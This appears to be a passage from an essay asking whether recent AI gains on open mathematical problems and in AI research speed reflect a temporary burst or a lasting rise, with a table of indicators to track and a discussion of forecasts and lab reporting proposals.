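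Other evidence suggests the rise will last. First Proof takes its problems from current research rather than old lists, and the best systems solved more of them in October than in June. The October release did not exhaust the famous problems, since the Riemann hypothesis and several others were resolved in November. New theorems also create new questions. Four other papers in the October release cite the theorem about zeta zeros, and Leech and colleagues found that it had already led to work outside the release.

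Better models complicate the picture because each one brings another part of the backlog within reach. With thousands of old problems and a new model every few months, a series of bursts could look like a lasting rise for years. The number of results alone won't separate the two, but these observations would help:

| What to record | After a burst | With a lasting rise |
|---|---|---|
| Valued results per year, from 2027 on | Fall as the old lists run down | Stay high or keep growing |
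| Age of the problems when AI solves them | Still mostly decades | More and more are only months old |
| Success rate on problems posed that year, at a fixed budget | Stays flat | Rises, or stays high as the problems get harder |
| Later work that depends on the results | Little after the first few months | Grows, including work by people outside the companies |

The second row needs care, because a solver that has run out of old problems will also turn to new ones. A fall in the age of the problems is a good sign only if the number of valued results does not fall too. Mathematicians would also have to judge value by something other than fame, since recent problems have had little time to become famous.

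Claims about AI research need the same kind of evidence. Instead of a list of open problems, the field may have a backlog of inefficient code and untried improvements that agents can work through only once. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration covers only about a year, and log-perplexity had been falling faster for about nine months when OpenAI published its data. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding, and neither series is long enough to show whether it does.

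Some of the missing data may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they divide their compute. It also gives a first set of figures for Anthropic. Several years of such reports could show whether progress stays fast when research compute grows no faster than before. If it does, extra thinking would be the most likely cause.
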